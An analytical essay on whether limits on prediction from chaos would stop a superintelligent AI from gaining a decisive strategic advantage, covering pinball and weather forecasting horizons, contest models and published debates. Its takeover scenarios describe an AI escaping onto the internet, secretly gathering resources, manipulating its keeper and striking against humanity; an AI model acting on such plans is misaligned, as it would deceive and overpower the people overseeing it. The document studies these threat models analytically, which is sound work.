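# Does an AI's advantage over humans survive limits on prediction that bind both?

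## The argument that unpredictability limits a superhuman AI

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems overpower humanity and take control of its future. Writers who consider this possible usually have in mind a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Critics have raised several objections, one of which is that unpredictability would limit even a superintelligence. To carry out a plan against opposition, an agent has to foresee the effects of its actions, but many things (the weather, markets, perhaps the behavior of a particular person) cannot be predicted more than a short time ahead, however clever the forecaster. The common reply is that people face the same limits, so an AI would only need to do better than people. Both claims can be true, so the dispute is about which advantages an AI could still have when nobody can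 see far ahead, and how large those advantages would have to be for it to win.

### The takeover at issue

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, sketches what he calls the "classic" takeover. An AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, uses that skill to improve itself very quickly (an intelligence explosion), and escapes onto the internet. It secretly gathers influence and resources, then strikes, removing humanity as a dominant player on Earth. Sotala also lists other routes, including a slow one in which companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems because it benefits them, until the systems make all the decisions. The classic route seems to require much more foresight than the slow one, which requires hardly any, because the AI must judge in secret, before it moves, that the strike will work.

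What such an AI must have before it strikes is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which shaped much of this debate. Katja Grace (2014) gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" in *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group.

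In Grace's summary, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage when it is far enough ahead of other projects in capability, and the definition doesn't mention perfection. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be good enough today. But the lead must be very large. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissenting note for Grace's summary, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

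*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) surveys expert views on AI. Among experts who expect humanity to lose control of a superintelligence, the central argument is that the system would be vastly better than people at strategic planning and execution, and so could outmaneuver any human effort to contain it. Unpredictability bears on the planning part of this argument.

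### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

The objection from unpredictability appeared within about two years of Bostrom's book. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), an essay on Bostrom, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence observed that anyone who forecasts a complex system has to simplify it, that every simplification adds uncertainty, and that the uncertainty grows quickly as the forecast reaches further ahead. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) challenged the intelligence explosion itself. He argued that the takeover story depends on an agent that rapidly gets better at predicting its environment by rewriting itself, and he used a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that self-modification alone can improve prediction only so far.

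The fullest version of the argument rests on chaos theory. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson make it in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. They start with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect. If the world were like that in practice, more intelligence would keep bringing more foresight, without limit.

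A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that nobody can predict its state far into the future. A chaotic system may still obey exact laws, and Laplace's intellect could predict it forever given perfect knowledge of the start. But knowledge is always approximate, and approximate knowledge of the start gives an approximate forecast only for a while. Heninger and Johnson list the reasons knowledge falls short: instruments record a finite number of digits, calculations introduce numerical errors, outside forces affect the system, and heat and quantum effects add fluctuations at the smallest scales. In most systems these errors stay small enough to ignore, but in a chaotic system they grow until the forecast is useless.

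Weather is the standard example. Simulations of the atmosphere do fairly well for a few days, and they have improved steadily. After about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate record. A system's forecasting horizon is the lead time beyond which no forecast beats a simple baseline like that record. The ten-day figure describes the simulations Heninger and Johnson considered, and the true horizon may be somewhat longer. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply to this family of arguments, puts it at two weeks. Better measurements can push a forecast closer to the horizon, but the gain in lead time grows only with the logarithm of the gain in precision.

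### Twelve bounces of a pinball

To show how fast prediction can fail, Heninger (2023) analyzed a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each 2 centimeters in radius, stand at the corners of a triangle with gaps of 5 centimeters between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball rebounds perfectly. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

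Suppose a second ball is launched parallel to the first, a tiny distance d to one side. Because the disk is curved, the two balls strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. For a disk of radius R, the angle a between those directions is at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so tilting the surface by a turns the outgoing path by 2a, and the two paths diverge by that angle. The balls then travel at least a distance L before they meet another disk, by which time they are at least 2aL apart. One bounce therefore multiplies their separation by at least 2L/R. If L is 5 centimeters and R is 2 centimeters, that is a factor of five.

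The error grows about fivefold with each bounce. Suppose it starts at the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a meter. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimeters. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit a disk dead center would miss it. A more precise launcher would not solve the problem. Below the scale of an atom, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that the more tightly a player fixes the ball's position, the less certain its velocity becomes, and the path becomes unpredictable after a similar number of bounces. According to AI Impacts, the limit holds for an arbitrary intelligence with an arbitrarily precise simulation of the machine.

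Human players fall far short of this limit. If the initial error is a tenth of a millimeter, which would be careful aim for a person, it grows at the same rate and exceeds the radius of a disk on the fourth bounce. A millionfold improvement in precision therefore adds eight bounces. Heninger acknowledges that a superintelligence with sharper cameras and better machining might out-predict people at eight bounces. So in this example, nobody can predict past the limit, but one forecaster can be far better than another below it.

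Heninger acknowledges a complication, which is that some people are very good at pinball. He notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a particular ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. They score where the ball's path is predictable and keep it out of the region where it bounces unpredictably. Heninger takes this as support for his view, because the experts improve by avoiding chaos rather than by predicting it.

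Several people who read *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the discussion site LessWrong thought it counted against Heninger's own argument. One of them quoted the essayist Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue. If that is so, the twelve-bounce limit hardly limits the score. The readers have a point, because Heninger's calculation limits only how well anyone can predict the ball on one part of the table. To conclude that it also limits how well anyone can play, we must assume that the player cannot keep the ball elsewhere.

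### What the argument rules out

Heninger and Johnson say that many tasks undoubtedly leave "ample headroom" above humans, but they claim that some do not, and that chaos theory can prove this in particular cases. People may be close to the best possible performance at a task for two different reasons. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, as with predicting a pinball's path many bounces ahead. People play chess, by contrast, well below the best possible level, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997.

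Much about a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town a month from now, but the town's average rainfall for that month is easy to look up. A superintelligence might find similar statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also drift unpredictably, which makes the averages unreliable too.

The chaotic system that matters most for a takeover is probably the human brain, and the evidence on it, collected in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), is mixed. Single nerve cells from several animals can behave chaotically, and so can small networks of them. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell fires chaotically until the animal meets an odor it has learned, then settles into a regular rhythm. Recordings from whole human brains are harder to interpret, and researchers disagree about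 whether normal activity is chaotic or just noisy. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty about the brain's state doubling every third to half of a second. *Chaos in Humans* concedes that people are plainly predictable in some respects, even long in advance, and that its answer is less clear than hoped. But it concludes that some brain activity becomes unpredictable in under a second, even to an observer with the best physically possible knowledge of the brain.

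Unpredictability defeats a plan that depends on foreseeing every step in a long chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a confined AI says something to its keeper, the remark slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends in factories turning out lethal nanotechnology. Heninger and Johnson, its main authors, call this ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic, and the AI can only guess what happens after that. Few people defend this kind of plan, though it is the kind that chaos most clearly rules out. Heninger and Johnson admit that the story is "not a crux for many people" and that they had met it only in conversation, never in writing.

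The other conclusions in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* are looser. One is that manipulation may be harder than some writers fear, because an AI that cannot simulate a person exactly cannot test a thousand speeches on the simulation and pick the one that works. A reader of the paper objected that human manipulators already do very well without any such simulation.

Heninger and Johnson also do not claim that chaos would protect humanity. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had argued in 2022 that people using specialized AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because raw intelligence matters less over long time spans. Heninger and Johnson thought this unlikely. In their view, the argument gives reason to expect a smaller gap in skill between the two sides, but no reason to expect a gap close to zero.

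### The reply that the limit binds humans too

The common reply, as a commenter on the pinball essay put it, is that "the AI doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". The commenter argued that the best human player, if freed from fatigue, distraction and illness, would win nearly every competition. If that player also had a precise internal clock for timing the flippers and could enter many contests in different places at once, ordinary people would never win again. None of this requires predicting the thirteenth bounce. Similarly, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that people and squirrels are both subject to chaos, which doesn't help the squirrels. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes the related reply that the argument from unpredictability proves too much, since it would equally show that humans cannot achieve anything. All these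 replies appeal to relative advantage, which means being better than one's rivals at something, however far from perfect everyone is.

Four such advantages come up repeatedly. An AI may be faster, responding to an event before its rivals have taken it in. Heninger and Johnson themselves name quicker reactions as one way an AI could outplay people at pinball. It may also attend to more things at once. A commenter in Grace's reading group imagined an AI and a human competing to devise trading strategies, and expected the AI to keep more in mind at one time and to test and revise its ideas sooner. An AI may act in many places in parallel, like a pinball player who enters every tournament. Finally, it may have better short-range models, which forecast more accurately within the prediction horizon but fail beyond it, as everyone else's do.

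It is far from obvious that any of this adds up to world domination. A player can win a pinball tournament by any margin, but a decisive strategic advantage requires a margin large enough to overcome all opposition, and luck may intervene. Noise is the variation in outcomes that none of the competitors can foresee, so it depends on who is competing. A coin toss is noise between two people, but a commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that a robot watching the coin through a high-speed camera may be able to call it. Irreducible error, a stricter notion, is the forecasting error that remains for even the best possible forecaster because the event itself is partly random. An example is the error in predicting the pinball's position after a few dozen free bounces, which no camera can reduce.

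An edge is the average gain per contest that comes from a relative advantage. Someone who wins 55 of every 100 one-dollar bets at even odds has an edge of ten cents a bet, even though they lose the other 45.

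## Does decisive advantage need foresight or only superiority?

Critics who think unpredictability would prevent a takeover believe that an AI needs foresight to win. People who reply that unpredictability hampers humans too believe that it only needs to be superior to its rivals. Written out in steps, the critics' objection runs as follows:

1. To take over the world, an AI must bring about a particular outcome a long way ahead, against people who are trying to prevent it.
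2. An agent can reliably bring about a distant outcome only if it can predict which actions will lead there.
3. No intelligence can predict the distant future of the systems that matter, because they are chaotic or noisy.
4. Therefore no AI can reliably take over the world.

The link between prediction and control comes from *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, where Heninger writes that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Neither he nor Johnson goes as far as the conclusion about takeover. The reply runs:

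1. Whatever stops an AI from predicting the distant future stops humans too.
2. The result of a contest depends on how the contestants compare with each other, however far both fall short of perfection.
3. An advanced AI would be better than humans in other respects, such as speed.
4. Therefore the AI keeps its lead, and can use it to take over.

Benthall reconstructs Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence as a list of propositions. The first, which resembles this reply, is that a system gains a decisive strategic advantage once it is intelligent enough compared with its rivals. Benthall provisionally accepts this to concentrate on whether such a system will ever exist, so he doesn't ask how much intelligence would be enough.

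### Whether control requires prediction

Even if the two sides agree about how far anyone can predict, they disagree about whether an agent has to foresee a distant outcome to bring it about. Chess suggests that it doesn't. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, observes that we can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human, but can easily predict that it will beat us. Stockfish doesn't compute everything that follows from the rules of chess. It chooses a good move, waits for the reply and chooses another.

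Chess is an easy case, though, because both players see the whole board and nothing random happens. Weather is a harder case, but people still manage without long forecasts because, as a reader of Heninger and Johnson pointed out, we have developed ways of handling whatever weather comes. Some unstable systems can be kept stable without any forecast. A rod balanced upside down on a pivot will normally fall over, but it stays up if the pivot vibrates fast enough.

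This kind of control requires repeated intervention because, as another reader noted, a chaotic system stops doing what you want once you lose contact with it. Opponents make this harder. If they are watching closely, they can correct for a disturbance with much less intelligence than it took to plan it, and they can make some of their decisions at random so that nobody can anticipate them. The objection rests on the false assumption that control always requires long-range prediction. But an AI that can't predict far ahead needs continuing access to whatever it is trying to control, which may be hard to get if it also has to hide what it is doing.

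### Does the objection prove too much?

Defenders of the reply say that if the objection were sound, people couldn't carry out long plans either. But people have traveled to the moon and survive in Antarctica. This seems to me a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos defeats planning in general.

The moon landing is a weaker answer to the objection as set out above, which is about taking over the world, because the astronauts had no opponent trying to stop them. If we replace "AI" with "human" in the objection, the conclusion is that no human can reliably take over the world, which is probably true. Many conquerors have wanted to, and none has succeeded. To use the human record against the objection, we would have to show that something other than unpredictability stopped them. One candidate is opposition from rivals who were about as capable. A reader of Heninger and Johnson argued that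 people can't get unbounded results from their intelligence largely because others of similar intelligence would stop them. On that view, a competitor with a much larger lead might succeed.

Defenders of the objection can also argue that luck, rather than good planning, may explain much of why some people and states became very powerful. Suppose 1,024 equally skilled commanders fight in pairs, the losers drop out, and chance alone decides each battle. After ten rounds, one commander will have won ten battles in a row and will appear exceptionally skilled. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) credits the AI researcher François Chollet with a related point, that the individuals who had a profound influence on history typically owed it to more than intelligence.

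This counter-reply is plausible, but it supports only a limited conclusion. "More than intelligence" could include inherited wealth or unusual determination as well as luck. And if luck often decided contests between human leaders, that may be because the leaders were closely matched, so we couldn't infer how often luck would save humans from a much more capable opponent.

The essay that argues the objection proves too much also discusses how much predictable structure humans have yet to discover. If we have already found nearly all of it, a superintelligence attempting a takeover would soon have to predict something chaotic, and would do no better at it than we do. The essay describes this as very difficult to show. Anyone arguing for it would have to allow for the progress that people still expect to make and rule out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic systems. According to the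 essay, there is no principled reason to think that little structure remains.

I think it's right that we have no reason to believe little structure remains to be found, and people do still seem to be finding more. For example, they can now design an mRNA vaccine in two days, as a commenter on the pinball essay mentioned. But the lack of such a reason isn't evidence that a lot remains, and an AI could use only some of whatever is left against people.

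### The same dispute about computation

A similar dispute concerns computing power. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the work grows so steeply that a version a few times larger becomes intractable. The writer Ramez Naam used this to argue against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lays out the steps of that argument and criticizes it. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are of this steep kind, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. This brings it only slightly greater rewards, which have small consequences in the long run, so AIs will have only small effects, even all together.

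Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks nearly all of them are questionable or false. One reason is that an agent seldom needs a perfect answer. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the traveling salesman problem, is a standard hard problem. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. One agent may also run far better code on far better hardware than another, even if the work grows just as steeply for both.

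Gwern also argues that a small lead can be worth a lot. Shipping companies have profit margins of a few percent, so a company that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would have a major advantage over its rivals. Small leads can also add up, as they do over several games of a chess match, and an AI can make many copies of itself. Large effects are possible even with diminishing returns. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, yet humans have driven many species to extinction and gone to the moon.

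Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the question of whether P equals NP, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly is also one that it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, noted that a negative answer would limit all ordinary digital computers, and might plausibly limit human brains as well. But it wouldn't rule out robots taking over the world. To defeat us, he wrote, they would only have to outsmart us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works.)

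Gwern's points about small leads and multiple copies carry over to chaos, but the point about imperfect answers doesn't carry over very well. The limits from complexity and chaos have a similar form. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that is a million times faster can handle an n that is only 20 larger, much as a million times more precision adds only about eight bounces to a pinball forecast. But approximation helps much less with chaos. A route slightly longer than the best one is almost as good, whereas no approximately correct forecast is available beyond the forecasting horizon.

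Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows, at most, that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. A reader of Heninger and Johnson similarly argued that an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, would be far more capable than humans without being omniscient.

### How much better is enough?

Aaronson's robots have to be smarter than us, but he doesn't say by how much, and the reply to the objection omits this too. Calling one competitor better than another only ranks them, but a decisive advantage requires a large margin.

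A commenter on the pinball essay made this point with the board game Go, in which a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. The commenter argued that even an infinitely intelligent player, if limited to legal moves, would lose to an average person with enough extra stones. Humans would start a conflict with an AI with many comparable advantages, including control of the factories, the armies and the power supply. Another commenter replied that this might be correct, but that people are busy giving AIs as many of these advantages as they can.

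Some of Gwern's examples obscure the fact that a small lead may not be decisive, because they come from contests such as horse races, where finishing a fraction of a second ahead wins the whole prize. But in a war, the side that narrowly loses a battle may keep most of its territory, rebuild and strike back.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a historical example of a very large lead that did not lead to domination. By its account, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of people who would die. The Soviet Union then built bombers and long-range missiles, and the opportunity faded. The example shows that a lead can expire, but it is little guide to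 what an AI would choose to do, because an AI might not share Eisenhower's scruples.

Pimpale therefore proposes a stricter test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to develop, and would plausibly be willing to do so. A lead may fail this test for several reasons. A new weapon may require slow and expensive physical experiments, or fail when first used in the field. The victim may still be able to retaliate, perhaps with a few surviving nuclear missiles. The secrets behind the lead may leak.

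The claim that an AI would be superior to humans could mean three things. The weakest is that it would be better on average, so it would tend to come out ahead over many contests. A stronger claim is that it would probably win one given contest, such as a particular cyberattack. The strongest is that it could defeat everyone permanently. The reply establishes the weakest claim if its premises are true, but a decisive strategic advantage requires the strongest. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. An AI that destroyed humanity and itself in the same war would not have achieved domination.

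### A model of one contest

A simple model shows how much these claims differ. Two sides compete, and the one with the higher performance wins. Each side's performance is its skill plus an independent random amount, and the difference in skill between them is d. The random amounts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, which measures how large they typically are.

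To find how often the better side wins, subtract the weaker side's performance from the better side's. On average the result is d. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is s² for each side. Variances of independent amounts add, so the variance of the result is 2s² and its standard deviation is s√2. The better side wins whenever the result is above zero, which happens with probability

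Φ(d / (s√2)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with average zero and standard deviation one falls below x. In this model the edge is d, and the edge-to-noise ratio is d / (s√2).

| Skill gap d | Chance that the better side wins |
|---|---|
| s/5 | 56% |
| s/2 | 64% |
| s | 76% |
| 2s | 92% |
| 3s | 98% |
| 4s | 99.8% |

Any gap above zero makes one side better on average, even if it wins only 51% of the time. To have a 95% chance of winning a given contest, a side needs a gap of about 2.3s. Winning for good is harder. Suppose a takeover requires the AI to win 20 separate contests without losing any. With a gap of 2s, it wins each contest 92% of the time but wins all 20 only about 19% of the time. With a gap of 4s, it wins all 20 over 95% of the time.

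The number 20 is only an illustration, and real contests wouldn't be independent. One early success might make later ones much easier, or a single strike might decide the whole outcome. An AI might also be able to recover from a lost contest. The model also leaves out any head start, such as the extra stones. Still, I think it shows why an advantage that looks impressive in a single contest might be far from decisive.

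At most, the objection shows that no AI could *reliably* take over. In the model, the weaker side wins 44% of the time if d is s/5, so noise can give victory to an AI that is less capable than its opponents. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of success could not take over reliably, but most people would find it alarming. The objection is more reassuring if an AI would wait until it was nearly certain to win.

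### How a limit can bind both sides equally

The reply starts from the premise that limits on prediction bind everyone equally. That premise could mean several things, and each affects the gap between the AI and humans differently.

In the contest model, it means that chance disturbs both sides to the same degree. More noise of this kind leaves the skill gap as it was but makes s larger. If d is 1 and s rises from 1 to 5, the better side is still better by exactly as much as before, but its chance of winning falls from 76% to 56%. So the reply is right that the AI keeps its lead, and the objection is right that the lead is worth less. (A single disturbance that affects both sides identically, like a headwind that slows two runners by the same amount, cancels out and changes nothing.)

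A limit might instead be a ceiling on performance, which neither side can exceed. A ceiling limits the gap itself, because the AI cannot be further above humans than the ceiling is. Suppose the best possible performance at some task is only s above the human level. Then even a perfect player beats humans just 76% of the time. If the ceiling is 4s above the human level, a perfect player almost always wins. The effect of a ceiling on the AI's advantage therefore depends on how close to it humans already are.

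Benthall's analysis of prediction suggests that some limits on forecasting are the same for everyone and others are not. According to Benthall, a forecaster can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better assumptions, or by getting better data. The limit on accuracy of calculation is the same for everyone, because no calculation can be better than perfect. Hardware limits speed, and an AI's hardware is very different from a brain. Benthall gives no upper bound for data, but an agent has to interact with the world to collect it.

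That last requirement could matter a great deal. A commenter on the pinball essay gave an example with invented numbers, in which published research puts the chance that spinach causes some illness at between 30% and 70%. A superintelligence might narrow that range to between 56% and 68% by combining every relevant document with grocery receipts and medical records. In a case like this, an AI that has only human data can't narrow the range further unless it can run its own experiments to get new measurements.

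Finally, a limit might be a forecasting horizon that ends both sides' foresight at the same point. Before the horizon, the gap between them can be as large as ever. Beyond it, neither side can predict anything useful. In Heninger's pinball game, even a machine that aimed with atomic precision could only guess where the ball would be after fifteen bounces, so it would have no advantage over a careful human if they bet on that position once, before the launch. If they could look again and place a new bet every few bounces, the machine would have its full advantage each time.

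## What a better model buys before a shared forecasting horizon

Two forecasters who face the same horizon rarely predict equally far ahead. A forecaster's reach is how far ahead they can predict a system, which depends on how accurately they know its present state and how good their model of it is. The shared horizon is the furthest that anyone's reach could extend. How much an AI gains from better prediction depends on how far its reach exceeds ours and on what it can do with the extra reach.

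### How far ahead a forecaster can see

In a chaotic system, three quantities determine a forecaster's reach. The starting error δ is the forecaster's initial uncertainty about the state of the system. The tolerable error Δ is the largest error at which the forecast is still useful. The growth rate λ describes how fast errors multiply, so that after a time t the error is

E(t) = δe^(λt).

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. If that happens at time T, then δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

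T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

On Heninger's pinball table, errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. If the tolerable error is the 2-centimeter radius of a disk, a person who aims to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict (ln 200)/1.61, or 3.3, bounces ahead. A machine that aims to within the width of an atom can predict 11.9 bounces ahead.

If a forecaster makes its measurements k times more precise, the starting error falls to δ/k and T rises by a fixed amount, (ln k)/λ, whatever T was before. On the pinball table, where each bounce multiplies the error by 5, 25 times the precision adds two bounces, and a million times the precision adds about 8.6. RealClimate (2008), a website run by climate scientists, describes the same pattern in weather. Even with a perfect model, each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by only a fixed period, in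 many cases just a few hours.

The 8.6 bounces gained from a millionfold improvement are a lot compared with what people can manage. Someone who aims to within a millimeter can predict 1.9 bounces ahead, and someone ten times more precise can predict 3.3. The improvement would extend the first person's reach more than fivefold and the second's more than threefold. If people could already predict 100 bounces ahead, it would extend their reach by less than a tenth. The logarithm limits how much time better measurement can add, but even a small addition may be several times the reach of rivals who can't predict far ahead.

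The formula assumes a perfect model, and a forecaster may also improve by correcting a faulty one. Suppose its map of the pinball table is slightly wrong, which adds a new error ε at every bounce, always in the same direction. After n bounces the total error is

5ⁿδ + ε(5ⁿ − 1)/4,

which for large n is close to 5ⁿ(δ + ε/4). The faulty map thus does as much damage as an extra starting error of ε/4. Once δ is much smaller than that, a more precise launch gains almost nothing, and only a better map helps.

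Real forecasts have improved by adding time in this way. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (Brisch and Kantz, 2019) cites an estimate that weather forecasts have extended about one day further ahead per decade over the past three or four decades. Google DeepMind's AI model has also added about a day to hurricane forecasts. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

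### Lorenz's finite horizon

In the formula, T grows without limit as δ shrinks toward zero, so a forecaster with enough precision could predict as far ahead as it liked. On the pinball table, only quantum mechanics prevents this. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit for systems like the atmosphere. He suggested that two states of such a system that differ only by a small observational error become, within a finite time, as different as two randomly chosen states, and that reducing the initial error can't lengthen that time.

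The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the smaller ones change faster. A high-pressure system may be thousands of kilometers across and last for days, while a cloud changes within minutes or hours. Errors in the small motions grow quickly and then spread to larger ones. A forecaster who removes the larger errors is left with smaller ones, which grow faster.

A made-up example shows why the total time stays finite. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from medium-sized motions to the largest, four days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, and half as long for each earlier step. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which never exceeds 16 days, however small the motion in which the error starts. In Lorenz's model, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks.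 The finite limit in his model required the smaller motions to carry enough of the energy.

Brisch and Kantz express this idea as a formula. Instead of a constant growth rate λ, they use a rate of aE^(−β), where a and β are positive constants, so the rate rises as the error E gets smaller. The reach then becomes

T = (Δ^β − δ^β)/(aβ).

As δ approaches zero, T rises toward a limit of Δ^β/(aβ). Brisch and Kantz estimated a = 0.1 and β = 0.63 from a published graph of error growth in an American weather model, with time in days and the largest possible error set to 1. The table gives the reach these constants imply if a forecast stays useful until its error reaches the maximum. For comparison, it also gives the reach under ordinary chaos, with a constant growth rate chosen so that the two columns agree in the first row.

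| Starting error as a share of the maximum | Reach under ordinary chaos | Reach with Brisch and Kantz's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12.2 days | 12.2 days |
| 1/100 | 24.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 1/1,000 | 36.5 days | 15.7 days |
| 1/10,000 | 48.6 days | 15.8 days |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 15.9 days |

Under ordinary chaos, a forecaster a hundred times more precise than its rival can predict a fixed number of days further ahead, however precise the rival is. With a finite horizon, the same advantage adds less than a day if the rival's starting error is already 1/100. A finite horizon therefore narrows the gap between forecasters who are already good, though a poor one remains well behind.

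The distance to the atmosphere's horizon is less clear. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days* traces the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. The physics behind a finite horizon still has support, including from *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), which argues that ordinary exponential growth does not fully describe turbulent flows. But *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* notes that Lorenz's theory is more widely accepted than the model he based it on, which used an equation for flow in only two dimensions.

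Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, and a record of the weather in 2020. For each of 732 starting times, they searched for small changes to the initial state that would make GraphCast's forecast match what happened next. The changes cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and none of the attempts failed. When they optimized a subset over a longer period, those forecasts kept some skill until day 33.

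It is hard to see how such starting states could exist if nothing could forecast the weather beyond two weeks, but Vonich and Hakim found them with hindsight and have no method for finding them in time to make a real forecast. The states also suited GraphCast better than another AI model, Pangu-Weather. At day four they reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, which was Pangu-Weather's largest reduction on any day. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so we can't tell from better forecasts alone how much of the original error lay in the starting states.

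Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They found that AI weather models lack the very rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on, and they attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small motions affect large ones only weakly, so the AI models may be missing little that matters. If they are right, the horizon for large-scale weather may be about twice as far away as people thought, which would give a better forecaster more room to gain an advantage.

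Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found a way to forecast better without measuring more. In a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything at the finest time step. Similarly, Pangu-Weather's forecasts keep their skill for 9.3 days when it runs in 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days in one-hour steps. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the AI models learn how small motions affect large ones without inheriting the rapid growth of small errors. An AI might therefore predict better than its rivals partly by leaving out the right details.

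### Where the gap between forecasters is widest

Suppose the careful person and the atom-precise machine both bet, before launch, on where the pinball will go. The table follows their errors.

| Bounces after launch | Person's error | Machine's error | Who can still predict the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 millimeters | 0.5 nanometers | Both |
| 3 | 1.25 centimeters | 12.5 nanometers | Both, though the person only roughly |
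| 4 | More than 6 centimeters | 62.5 nanometers | Machine |
| 8 | Useless | 0.04 millimeters | Machine |
| 11 | Useless | 5 millimeters | Machine |
| 12 | Useless | 2.4 centimeters | Neither |

At the first bounce, the machine is a million times more precise, but this doesn't help it if the bet is only on which disk the ball will hit, because both predict that correctly. The period in which only the machine can predict the ball lasts 8.6 bounces, which is the difference between their reaches and the number the formula gives for a millionfold improvement.

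If the forecasters are scored on the size of their errors, the gap between them changes more gradually. While both errors are small, the gap grows at the same rate as the errors. It is widest when the worse forecaster's error reaches its maximum, then shrinks as the better forecaster's error rises toward the same maximum.

Vonich and Hakim compared ordinary GraphCast forecasts with improved ones that differed only in their starting states. The improved forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as the ordinary ones were on day 5, but by around day 37 they were no better. The improved starting states relied on hindsight, so the early gap was larger than any real forecaster could expect.

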